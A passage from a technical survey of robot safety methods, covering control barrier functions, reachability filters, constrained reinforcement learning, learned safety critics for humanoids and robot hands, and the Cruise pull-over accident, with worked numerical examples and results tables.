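The second term is the distance the robot needs to stop, 0.56 m. So h = 0.44 m is the gap that would remain if it braked as hard as it could now. Ames and colleagues give a general method, which is to choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and let h be the smallest margin that would occur during it. The distance d alone would not work as h because its rate of change, −v, doesn't depend on the robot's present acceleration, so the filter could not use the condition to choose between braking and speeding up.

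If u is the acceleration toward the wall, then dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u, and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

At γ = 5 per second, the limit is 2 × (5 × 0.4375/1.5 − 1) = 0.92 m/s², so the robot may still speed up. At γ = 1 per second, the limit is −1.42 m/s², so the robot must brake at 1.42 m/s² or harder. The last column below shows where a robot moving at a steady 1.5 m/s has to start braking.

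| Filter | Limit at 1 m from the wall | Starts braking at |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only at the edge of the safe set | None yet | 0.56 m |
| Barrier function, γ = 5 | May accelerate at up to 0.92 m/s² | 0.86 m |
| Barrier function, γ = 1 | Must brake at 1.42 m/s² or harder | 2.06 m |

In the model, all three filters keep the robot from hitting the wall. γ determines only how early and how gently the robot slows down.

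Now suppose the floor is slick and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s². It needs 1.125 m to stop but has only 1 m, so it hits the wall at 0.5 m/s even if it brakes immediately and as hard as it can. The filter still calculates that there is 0.44 m to spare, and with γ = 5 it would let the robot accelerate. The proof is correct, but its guarantee holds only if the robot can brake as well as the model assumes.

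A low γ can hide such an error. A robot that approaches from farther away at 1.5 m/s with γ = 1 starts to brake 2.06 m from the wall and never has to brake harder than about 0.84 m/s², which is possible on the slick floor. With γ = 5, it starts to brake at 0.86 m and hits the wall. The theorem does not guarantee the extra protection of a low γ, which disappears if the robot first sees the wall from 1 m away. Putting the worst expected braking, 1 m/s², into the model is safer, but the robot then has to slow down earlier on every floor, including dry ones.

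Hsu and colleagues reject the complaint that such proofs claim absolute safety. In their view, a guarantee states the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen. That describes the mathematics fairly, but somebody still has to make sure that the conditions hold in a real setting such as a kitchen. In the doctoral thesis *Applied Safety Critical Control* (2020), Gurriet found it very difficult to carry guarantees over from theory to real robots, and reported that engineers used very little of the theory and typically set safety margins from experience or rules of thumb.

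### Shielding and predictive filters

Some filters run a short simulation before every action instead of computing a safe set in advance. In *model predictive shielding*, the engineer supplies a fallback controller, such as one that brakes hard. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback. If the simulated robot comes safely to rest, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the filter switches to the fallback, which the previous step's simulation already showed would bring the robot safely to rest.

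At every step, a *predictive safety filter* searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a known safe state and whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. It carries out only that first action, then searches again. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* that avoiding forbidden states is often not enough, since a car that stays in its lane may still weave from side to side. They add guarantees that the vehicle settles onto its intended course.

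Two equally safe filters can differ in how often they interrupt the policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) takes three designs that rely on a fallback and compares the states in which each does not override the policy. How often a filter interrupts depends heavily on the quality of its fallback. If the home robot's only fallback is to brake in a straight line, the filter will block some actions that a sidestep would have made safe.

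### A drone that corrected its own model

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used reachability to protect a four-rotor drone while it learned to follow a target height. Their model had two variables, height and vertical speed. Touching the floor, or the ceiling 2.8 m above it, counted as failure. To account for effects the model left out, the calculation allowed for an unknown extra acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

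The drone never crashed in the first experiment, although it started in mid-air with a policy whose parameters were all zero and so went into free fall. Near the floor, the filter commanded full thrust and the drone levelled off. Control then switched rapidly between the filter and the policy for a while, which slowed the learning. After about 40 seconds the policy could make the drone climb, and after 60 seconds the drone roughly followed the target, which was at times only 10 cm above the floor.

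The limit of 1.5 m/s² was a cautious guess. If such a limit is too high, the safe set shrinks and the robot can hardly practise, but if it is too low, the guarantee fails. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimated the missing force from flight data with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives a best estimate and a range of uncertainty for each state. They then used the range expected to contain the true value 95% of the time as the new limit.

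This correction nearly went wrong. After 10 seconds of flight, the computer had too little data and produced a safe set that was too large. A separate check prevented an accident by continually comparing the measured forces with the range during flight and handing control to the safe controller when the two no longer agreed well. With 20 seconds of data, the computer produced a better safe set, and the drone went back to following its target.

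In the last experiment, the team placed a fan near the floor and switched it on during the flight. The model did not include the airflow. When the drone flew with the reachability filter but without the check on forces, it hit the ground repeatedly. With the check added, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air. The fan reproduced the slick floor problem on a real machine, and the result shows that a filter can monitor its own model to some extent.

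The check that ran on the drone gives only a local guarantee, which covers whether the safe controller is moving in the right direction at that moment. It also needs some warning of danger. The drone had time to retreat because the fan's effect grew as it descended, but a robot that steps onto a wet tile may not detect the lack of grip until it has to brake.

### A humanoid among pedestrians

A walking humanoid has far more variables than height and speed. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by placing the filter one level above the walking policy, which moves the robot's legs. The robot is a Unitree G1, 1.32 m tall and about 40 kg. Its walking policy receives a velocity command that sets how fast to move forward, move sideways and turn. SHIELD adjusts this command and leaves control of the legs to the policy.

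The model behind SHIELD is extremely simple. It treats the humanoid as a point on a map that moves exactly as commanded. Real humanoids sway and lag, so the team recorded about six minutes of walking with each walking policy and trained a neural network to predict the difference between command and movement, including how much it varies. The filter then applies a barrier condition to the average outcome:

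E[h(x_{k+1})] ≥ α h(x_k)

Here k counts the control steps, E is the average over the predicted variation, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, the expected margin may shrink by at most a tenth in one step. An α closer to 1 makes the robot more cautious. The engineer chooses an acceptable probability of leaving the safe set within a certain number of steps, and the program calculates α from it.

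The team tested the filter with two walking policies, one of which came from the manufacturer. In a test with a single obstacle, a path planner alone didn't keep the robot clear, because the robot didn't follow the planned route exactly. With an ordinary barrier filter that lacked the learned correction, the robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long. With SHIELD, the robot walked past the obstacle. Outdoors, a person with a joystick steered the robot straight at pedestrians, and the filter made it avoid them.

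These hardware tests are persuasive demonstrations, but they don't show how rare collisions would be. The formal guarantee covers only one obstacle, although the robot walked among several. It also assumes a limit on how far the real margin can fall below the predicted one. The team derived this limit from the length of a step.

The guarantee also weakens with time, because the risks from successive periods add up. In the team's simulations each period lasted ten steps of 0.01 s, so an hour contains 36,000 periods. Even if the limit on the risk in each period were one in a million, the limit for an hour would be 3.6%. The true risk may be much lower, but the proof does not establish that. The calculation also does not cover falls, since h measures only the distance to obstacles.

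### Slowing down without leaving the path

Filters can also disrupt a policy. Many recent policies learn from recordings of people steering a robot rather than by trial and error. A *diffusion policy*, for instance, starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of actions like those in the recordings. If a barrier filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid somebody's hand, the arm may end up in a position that the recordings don't contain, and the policy may fail to return it to a familiar one.

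*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that changes only the arm's speed. The arm slows down or stops along the policy's path and continues when the way is clear. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are much the same whether the arm moves slowly or quickly.

A thousand times a second, the filter takes the next short stretch of the path and adds a movement that brings the arm to a complete stop. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during this movement and all the space the person could reach in the same time, given a maximum speed and the possible measurement error. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm continues. If they do, it carries out the last stop that passed the check. For jobs that involve contact, the filter permits an overlap as long as the arm's energy stays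 within a limit, which is 0.265 joules against a hand that can move away and 0.001 joules near an eye.

The team ran three tasks on a real arm, with 30 attempts each. In the first, the arm sorted red blocks while a person picked up green ones from the same table. In the second, it took blocks from a moving hand, and in the third, it put a fork into a mouth. The mouth was a hole in a printed face, except in a few demonstrations with a person. SmolVLA, listed in the table, is a general-purpose policy that also takes instructions in words.

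| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% |

The filter had hardly any effect on success. Every attempt without it broke the safety rule at some point, and none did with it. An attempt broke the rule as soon as the arm and the person could have collided with too much energy, whether or not they did.

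On the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 43% of attempts with a barrier filter and 80% with the new filter, which slowed the arm down on its path. The difference was greater in simulation, where average success over three tasks was 4% with the barrier filter and about 70% with the new one. Römer and colleagues were testing their own design, so the size of the gap may depend on how they set up the barrier filter. But their recordings of the arm's path support their explanation that the barrier filter often pushed the arm out of the region that the training data covered.

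This result is encouraging for the box-moving arm, which can stop anywhere along its path and stay there. The home robot can't always do that, since halting in mid-stride may tip it over.

### Too many variables

The usual objection to reachability is the amount of memory and computation it needs. A computer that stores V for 100 values of each variable needs 10,000 entries for the drone's height and speed. For six variables it needs a trillion, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. A version of the G1 with 37 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) has 74 positions and speeds. Barrier functions don't need a table, but somebody has to find a valid h, and there is no general method for doing that for complicated robots.

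Control theorists have several replies. One, shown in *SHIELD*, is to do the calculation for a much simpler model. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) is a tutorial on building barrier functions this way for flying, walking and wheeled robots. But the guarantee then depends on how well the robot follows the simple model's commands. In a humanoid, a learned policy carries out those commands, so the guarantee requires trusting that policy, which the filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

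Shielding avoids the table by checking one escape manoeuvre at a time instead of every possible state. This takes much less computation, but it can block an action that would have been safe with a different manoeuvre. Another option is to train a neural network to estimate V, as Chen, Li and colleagues did for the 37-degree G1 in *λ-Reachability* (2026), but a learned estimate does not come with a proof.

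### What the sensors miss

All these calculations start from a measured state. If the robot in the wall example is really 0.5 m away when its sensor reads 1 m, it can no longer stop, and the filter will let it continue. Most of the theory assumes accurate measurements, and the experiments made this assumption easier to satisfy. A motion-capture system in the laboratory tracked Fisac and colleagues' drone. Yang and colleagues' humanoid used its own laser scanner, but the filter treated each obstacle as a cylinder with a radius of 0.3 m, which fits a standing adult better than it fits a dog.

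Engineers can add a known measurement error to the safety margin, as Römer and colleagues do. They can also treat everything the robot has not yet seen as an obstacle. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot in unfamiliar but motionless surroundings will never collide if it always keeps enough visible free space to stop in. Such a robot would slow down at the end of a hallway until it could see around the corner.

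The proof holds only if space that looks free is actually free. A glass door can break this condition, and so can a toddler who runs into space that was free a moment ago. Some methods account for hidden moving objects by assuming that somebody may emerge from behind any obstacle at top speed. Even with perfect sensors, the proof does not cover non-geometric dangers, such as the heat of a full cup.

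### The robot that will not move

The more possibilities a filter guards against, the fewer actions it permits. Researchers call the extreme case the *freezing robot problem*. A robot that assumes everybody nearby may do the worst possible thing may find no movement that is certain to be safe, and so stay where it is. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving cars that could not find a guaranteed gap in moderate traffic and took the motorway exit instead of merging.

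Römer and colleagues answer part of this objection, because their filter assumed worst-case human movement and the arm still finished its tasks. But the arm worked at a table, where it only had to wait for a hand to move away. A robot passing someone in a narrow hallway may wait much longer, and if it waits in a doorway, it also blocks the person.

One remedy is to replace the worst case with a prediction. A filter can use how someone walks to rule out movements that seem unlikely, or it can require only that the probability of a collision stay below a limit. Hsu and colleagues warn that both methods weaken the guarantee. The first generally no longer guarantees safety for all time unless people behave as assumed, and the second fails when someone does what the prediction rated as improbable. They accept occasional failures for a robot vacuum cleaner, where the stakes are low, but not for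 a car. A humanoid that carries boxes past children weighs far more than a vacuum cleaner, and the prediction may rate it as improbable that a child will suddenly turn and run back for a toy.

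## The case for safety that the robot learns

The barrier function for the robot approaching a wall was a single line of algebra, but nobody knows how to write one for a robot hand that turns a wineglass between its fingertips. The hand may have 16 joints, several fingers touch the glass at once, and a movement too small for a camera to detect can make the glass slip. Many roboticists who work on learning conclude that the robot has to learn the boundary of its safe set from data.

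Learning has replaced hand-written rules in much of AI, and in *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) ask why safety should be an exception. They argue that failures are easy to recognise but hard to specify in advance. A tilt sensor shows that a robot has fallen, but nobody can list every combination of posture and speed that makes a fall inevitable. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that a slipping foot and a firm step can be nearly identical at the moment of contact but end differently. In learned safety, the designer labels only the failures, and a network learns from experience which situations lead to them.

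*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2020) is an early example. Its method learns a graded score for how safe each action is in each state, without a model of how the robot moves. The method can guarantee safety only after it has finished learning the score, but using the unfinished score during learning prevented many failures.

### A limit on average harm

A common approach, *constrained reinforcement learning*, keeps a single policy and adds a limit to its training. The designer defines a cost, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the computer searches for the policy π that solves

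maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and d the limit. This has the same form as Liu's requirement for a finished policy. The usual way to solve it is to train the policy on reward − λ × cost, where the *multiplier* λ is the current price of a collision. After each round of practice, the computer adjusts the price:

new λ = max{ 0, λ + α(J_C − d) }

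If the policy exceeded the limit, λ rises, and if it stayed below, λ falls. The number α sets how fast.

Suppose the box-moving arm can take a shortcut close past the shelf, which saves time worth 0.2 in reward but causes a collision on 6% of attempts. It can also take a longer route that never causes a collision. Let d be 0.01 and α be 10. At first λ is 0, so the arm takes the shortcut, and each round raises λ by 10 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.5. After seven rounds, 0.06λ exceeds 0.2 and the long route scores higher. The arm then takes the long route and λ falls by 0.1 a round, until two rounds later the shortcut scores higher again. From then on, the arm takes the shortcut in one round out of six. Collisions average exactly 1%, as the limit requires, but the rate in every shortcut round is six times the limit. If a round consists of 100 attempts, the arm hits the shelf about 42 times before it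 first changes route.

Real policies change more gradually than this, but they do oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes costs and multipliers that oscillated throughout training, and proposes update rules from control engineering to reduce the oscillation. In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) attribute it to multipliers that change more slowly than the policy. Their update also responds to the latest change in cost, and they add a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. In a gear-assembly task on a real robot, their policy succeeded more often and pressed less hard.

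Even with steadier multipliers, the policy is not guaranteed to stay within the limit on every action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy may break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting, and cautions against confusing the method with a hard safety filter. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the theory guarantees the best policy only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

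Even a policy that meets the limit may fail often. A limit of 0.01 failures per episode allows 100 failures in 10,000 episodes. If the home robot carries 50 boxes a day and each trip is an episode, that is an average of one failure every two days. The robot also meets the limit if one box in every hundred is made of glass and it drops only those. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a fall ten seconds from now counts for less than 1% of a fall now.

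### Predicting failure

A multiplier shapes the policy during training but does not check what the robot is about to do. A safety critic does, by estimating the risk of each proposed action. It satisfies the recursion

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the proposed action, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and c(s) is 1 if the robot has already failed and 0 otherwise. Q is 1 after a failure and otherwise equals the average risk at the next step multiplied by γ. The computer adjusts a neural network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree on all the steps it has recorded, so this method needs no equations of motion. When Q is above a threshold, the robot can stop, pick another action or hand over to a different policy.

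If γ were 1, Q would be the probability of ever failing. A smaller γ gives less weight to failures further ahead. With γ = 0.55, a collision that is certain to happen in five steps scores 0.55⁵ = 0.050, and one that is certain to happen in six scores 0.028. At a threshold of 0.05, the robot gets at most five steps' warning. A larger γ gives earlier warning, but it also assigns risk to so many states that the critic may no longer separate safe ones from unsafe ones.

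The critic Q also differs from the value V in reachability analysis because Q is for a robot that keeps following its policy, while V is for one that does its best from now on. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that early in training, when the policy acts almost at random, even a careful step often precedes a fall, so the critic learns to rate the careful step as dangerous. They therefore trained the critic where failures were tolerable, on a policy that already avoided actions rated as dangerous, and then reused it while the robot learned a new task. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling of objects with a five-fingered hand, this led to far fewer falls and drops than standard methods.

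### Recovery RL

With either a multiplier or a fixed penalty, one policy must both do the job and avoid harm, and these aims often conflict. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) splits them between two policies. The task policy learns only from the reward. Whenever the critic scores its proposed action above the threshold, a recovery policy trained only to lower Q acts instead.

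Before the job, the critic and the recovery policy train on recordings that include failures. During the job, all three networks keep learning. If the recovery policy takes over, the computer stores the result as though the task policy's proposal had caused it. Without this relabelling, the task policy could not learn that certain proposals always end in an interruption, and it rarely succeeded.

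The team tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks. Four involved steering past walls or obstacles, one of them from images alone. In the other two, a gripper had to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any, once with a second arm moving through the workspace. The team compared Recovery RL with learning without constraints and with five earlier safety methods, including a fixed penalty, several multiplier methods and the method of Srinivasan and colleagues. Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method.

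The team also tested Recovery RL on a da Vinci surgical robot, which has delicate and expensive arms. The robot had to learn from small overhead camera images to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next best method. This is a good result, but the team ran each method only three times and, on hardware, compared Recovery RL only with a multiplier method and learning without constraints. The ratio also doesn't show the number of accidents, since 300 successes with three collisions score about the same as 100 with one.

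The remaining failures had different causes. In the simulated block task without the second arm, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had flagged the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any violation, because the critic had rated those movements as acceptable, even though it had trained on 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which showed a violation.

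### A filter for a whole humanoid

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, also separate the job from safety, but their filter corrects an action instead of handing over control. Their critic learns a different quantity:

Q(s, a) = max{ p(s), min_a′ Q(s′, a′) }

The number p(s) measures how far any part of the robot has entered a forbidden region and is negative while the robot is outside. Q follows the reachability recursion with its signs reversed, so it is the deepest intrusion that will occur even if the robot acts as well as it can after action a. One network approximates Q from recorded steps, and a second network supplies the best next action.

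A third network is the filter. It learns to turn the proposed action a_p into an executed action a_e that minimises

‖a_e − a_p‖² + λ max{ 0, Q(s, a_e) + δ }

The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalises any predicted intrusion, with δ as a safety margin. When every action is unsafe, an ordinary filter has no solution, but this formula still has a minimum, so the filter chooses roughly the least harmful action. The task policy trains with the filter on and receives only the ordinary reward, so it learns to account for the corrections. In a simulated driving task, a policy trained without the filter collected less than half as much reward once the filter was on.

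The main test used a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints. The robot had to walk at a commanded speed while keeping every part of its body out of regions that represented people. In a harder version, it was also pushed at the start. Each figure below comes from 4,096 runs, and a run counts as safe if the robot never entered a region, even if it fell over.

| Method | Safe runs, walking | Reward, walking | Safe runs, pushed |
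|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% |
| Barrier filter, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% |

FAITH cut the number of unsafe walking runs from about 800 to 2 and kept 97% of the reward. The barrier filter, which treats the robot as a point on a map, was just as safe but lost more of the reward. With a looser setting, the barrier filter earned a reward of 2,362, nearly identical to FAITH's, but had about 12 unsafe runs. When the robot was pushed, the difference in safety between the two filters was small enough to be due to chance. These results are therefore much stronger evidence for using a filter than for learning one.

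The barrier filter could not control how the robot fell. When a push was too strong to resist, FAITH let the robot lose its balance and fall away from the protected region, although nobody had written a rule for falling away from people. In the runs where every method failed, the average deepest intrusion was 0.25 m without a filter, 0.17 m with the best barrier filter and 0.15 m with FAITH. Around 600 of the 4,096 pushed robots still entered a region, although for some of them this may have been unavoidable.

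The team also ran the controller on a real G1, with boxes in place of a person. After a light push it stayed upright and clear of the boxes, and after a strong one it fell away from them onto its legs and torso. In a home, a robot that falls away from one resident could land on another. Zhang and colleagues describe these tests as qualitative demonstrations and report no safety rates for the hardware. They also state that the filter has no formal guarantee and that their measure does not account for how hard the robot hits anyone.

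The result also depends on the training settings the designer chooses. In a simple test with a vehicle on a line, the filter kept every run safe that could be safe. When the team cut the maximum weight λ to a quarter, the filter kept almost none of those runs safe.

### Holding on to a wineglass

A real robot hand has now held a wineglass. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-joint hand to move a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck to arbitrary positions between its fingers, with the hand facing in any direction. They counted dropping the object as a failure.

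The team trained the policy entirely in simulation. Each episode began with a random grasp from a set of more than 400,000, and the fingertips started out unrealistically sticky and became more slippery as the policy improved. The team also varied friction, masses and sensor delays at random so that the policy would cope with the real hand. One version of the policy received the object's position from a motion-capture system, while the other had only a depth camera on the wrist.

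The team then froze the policy and trained a filter on top of it, adapting a method for humanoids called ResSafe. The filter adds a correction δ to the policy's action, and at each step it earns

r = 1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/n)

where n is the number of joints. The filter earns something for every step in which the object stays in the hand, and earns most when it changes nothing. An episode ends without further reward when the object is more than 0.3 m from the hand. If the filter shifts every joint command by half its maximum, it earns 0.89 at w = 0.5 but only 0.67 at w = 2, so a high w discourages corrections. The team varied w during training and gave it to the network as an input, which lets a user adjust the filter's caution later without retraining. Training the filter took about 4 hours per object, compared with about 30 hours or more for the policy.

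In simulation, the team compared this filter with two that use a learned reachability critic. One switches to a fallback policy when the critic predicts a drop, and the other searches for the nearest action that the critic accepts. The results are for the rubber duck, with 50 goals in each of 1,024 simulated hands.

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Average time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
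| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Added correction, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |
| Reachability, nearest accepted action | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Reachability, switch to fallback | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |

Chuang and colleagues suggest the reason is that a tiny difference in how the fingers move can make an object fall without warning, even when the hand seems to hold it firmly. A reachability filter has to predict the fall, whereas the added correction adjusts every action slightly and may keep the grasp firmer throughout. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only one object, and the team built and tuned both rival methods itself.

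The evaluation on the real hand is unusually large, with 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours. Each row below covers 1,200 goals in runs of 500 seconds.

| Policy's input | Filter | Goals reached | Drops | Average time to first drop or end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Off | 95.2% | 16 | 334 s |
| Motion capture | On | 91.5% | 4 | 465 s |
| Wrist camera | Off | 71.8% | 88 | 228 s |
| Wrist camera | On | 66.7% | 46 | 354 s |

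The filter prevented three quarters of the drops with motion capture and almost half with the camera. It also made the hand miss more goals, since the filter doesn't receive the goal as an input. Even the best combination dropped something more than once an hour, which would be tolerable with a harmless object but not with a knife.

With the camera, the filter reduced drops of the wineglass only from 51 to 40, and these made up most of the remaining drops. Drops of the other three objects combined fell from 37 to 6. When the team replayed the camera images, the position estimates for the knife and the wineglass contained occasional large errors that had not occurred in the simulation. Sensor quality limits how well a learned filter can work, as it does for a calculated one.

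The filter did worse on jobs that neither it nor the policy had practised. The hand picked up a duck lying on its side and set it upright in 7 of 10 attempts without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. It screwed a lightbulb into a socket in 4 of 5 attempts without the filter and 3 of 5 with it. The samples are tiny, and the team used a different setting of w, but a filter trained to keep hold of an object may well interfere when the job is to put it down.

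### Where the data run out

The main objection to learned safety is that a network returns a number for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and nothing in the number shows that it is a guess. Recordings of failure are usually the scarcest, because people avoid making them and an improving policy visits dangerous states less and less often. The critic is therefore least reliable near the boundary it is supposed to find. Calculated filters have a related weakness, as the slick floor showed, but an engineer can at least read the assumption about braking in the equations.

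Some remedies take little extra work. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained two critics and used the higher of their two risk predictions. Zhang and colleagues kept old recordings of unsafe behavior and sometimes let the network that supplies the best next action control the robot, so that the critic could be trained on the results. When they left out this second step in the test with the vehicle on a line, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to an average of 84% and varied widely between repetitions.

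Feng and colleagues went further and trained a program to look for the gaps. They wanted a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid's balancing policy can still bring it back to a steady stance within three seconds, so that it can switch to that policy before it is too late. To generate the data, a simulated G1 has to reach each posture by moving, because many randomly chosen postures would push its limbs through each other or through the floor, and the simulator would then produce nonsense.

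Their method repeats a cycle:

1. The simulated robot tries to regain its balance from the states recorded so far, and the monitor learns from the outcomes.
2. A second estimate measures how uncertain the monitor is in each state. It comes from another network that learns to match the monitor but includes a fixed random part, so the two agree where there are data and tend to disagree elsewhere.
3. An exploring policy learns to steer the robot into states of high uncertainty, while avoiding those from which the monitor is confident that the robot will fall.
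4. The balancing policy takes over from these new states, and the results join the data.

After 30 rounds, which took about six hours, the monitor treats any state that is still uncertain as unrecoverable.

The team tested the monitor on states that followed unfamiliar pushes. Over the 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states it correctly identified rose from 67% to 89%, and in the hardest group from 43% to 87%. This mainly means fewer needless alarms. The more dangerous mistake is labeling an unrecoverable state as recoverable, and about 6% of the states the finished monitor labeled recoverable were not.

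The monitor was accurate partly because of how it was trained. A network trained only by recursion learns partly from its own guesses, so its errors can spread from one state to the next. Feng and colleagues therefore also ran many complete simulations from selected states and trained the monitor on their outcomes. In a simple test system, this reduced the share of wrong "recoverable" verdicts from about 11% to 6%. On the humanoid, an earlier method that learned only from the recursion raised the alarm in more than 86% of harmless states, which would have made the robot useless.

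The last test was whether the monitor prevents falls. A simulated G1 walked under random pushes, once with a good walking policy and once with a policy degraded by heavy sensor noise and blackouts.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.05 s | 0% | 0% |
| Good | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% |
| Degraded | No push | 35.0% | 10.6% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% |

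With the good policy, the monitor predicted every fall and raised no alarms during normal walking. Yet it prevented only about a quarter of the falls under the longest pushes, because the balancing policy could not save the robot. With the degraded policy, it prevented more than half. Better data therefore greatly improve detection, but early warning is of limited use without a good fallback. The team also demonstrated the monitor on a real G1 but did not measure how often the robot fell.

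Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's scores are uncalibrated, so a predicted failure probability of 10% need not mean that the robot falls one time in ten. The search for gaps also depends on what the exploring policy can do. In a test with a simulated car, exploration covered 66% of the recoverable states when the car could only steer, and 92% when it could also slide sideways. On the humanoid, the exploring policy could shift the hips and push the torso forward or backward, so it would probably never have found the postures caused by a child hanging from one of the robot's arms.

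## Does stopping leave the robot in a safe state?

At the last moment, a gate switch, a safety filter and a learned balance monitor all either stop the robot or hand it to a fallback controller that should stop it. If the stop itself can injure someone, all three protect people less well than they seem to.

A robot arm bolted to a pedestal is usually harmless without power because it stays in place. A walking robot falls over, and a drone drops, hitting the floor at about 7.4 m/s from a height of 2.8 m. A car stays upright, but it may stop in a lane of fast traffic or on top of a person.

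### Why a walking robot needs power to stand

When a humanoid loses power, its knees and hips give way, even if it was standing still, because its motors hold its joints in place. Its small feet also give it little area to balance over. ISO uses the term *actively controlled stability* for a robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

A common approximation treats the robot as a pendulum balanced on its end:

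d²x/dt² = (g/h) x

Here x is the horizontal distance from the foot to the robot's centre of mass, h is the height of the centre of mass, and g is 9.81 m/s². If h is 0.7 m, which is plausible for the 1.32 m tall Unitree G1, an uncorrected lean of 1 cm grows to 21 cm within a second. The balance controller prevents this by shifting the robot's weight or making it take a step.

The same equation shows how far ahead of its centre of mass a walking robot must put its foot to stop in a single step. The distance is v/√(g/h), where v is the robot's speed, which gives 0.27 m at 1 m/s and 0.53 m at 2 m/s. So the robot may first respond to a stop command by swinging a leg forward, into a space that may contain a toy or somebody's foot.

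If a 40 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops from 0.7 m to 0.1 m, it releases about 235 joules. That is almost 900 times the 0.265 joules that the speed filter Römer and colleagues tested on a robot arm allowed for contact with a hand that can move away. Only part of the energy of a fall would reach a person underneath.

Designers therefore leave the motors powered during an emergency stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a category 1 emergency stop on an earlier version of Digit, a warehouse humanoid. The motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling. On a humanoid, this kind of stop needs the motors, the balance controller and its sensors, so a stop triggered by a fault in one of these depends on the part that has failed.

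### A car that pulled over with a person underneath

A car does not need to balance, but its software can still choose the wrong way to reach a safe state. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped.

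The Cruise car then tried to pull over. It travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) with the woman underneath, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles order that suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

The Cruise car was pulling over, which its designers had intended as a safety measure because, after a minor collision, a car at the roadside is usually less of a danger to others than one in the middle of the lane. In November 2023 Cruise filed a recall report for 950 vehicles with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Cruise traced the problem to its collision-detection software, which could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the accident for Cruise, concluded that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact from the side.

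Cruise estimated that without a correction, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal such a rare fault. The correction made the car stay still in such cases, but a rule never to move after a collision would be dangerous on a motorway. Which state is safe depends on what has just happened and who is nearby, and the Cruise car was badly wrong about who was nearby.

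### The chance that a stop will work

In a design for humanoids by roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and the engineering company Siemens, a stop command starts a fallback controller that brings the robot to a neutral standing pose with its arms at its sides. People can then attach a support harness and switch the robot off, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*. But returning to the neutral pose can be risky if the robot is holding something, standing on a slippery floor or surrounded by people.

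The neutral pose is also safe only temporarily, because the robot needs power to stay standing. In a laboratory, somebody brings the harness, but a home robot would have to sit or lie down before its battery ran out.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define how likely a stop is to succeed from a given state x:

V(x) = Pr( the robot reaches the final pose within the time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way | the stop begins in x )

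The engineer chooses a required probability α, and a state counts as *stoppable* if V(x) is at least α. If 97 of 100 stops from a state would end safely, that state is stoppable at α = 0.95 but not at α = 0.99.

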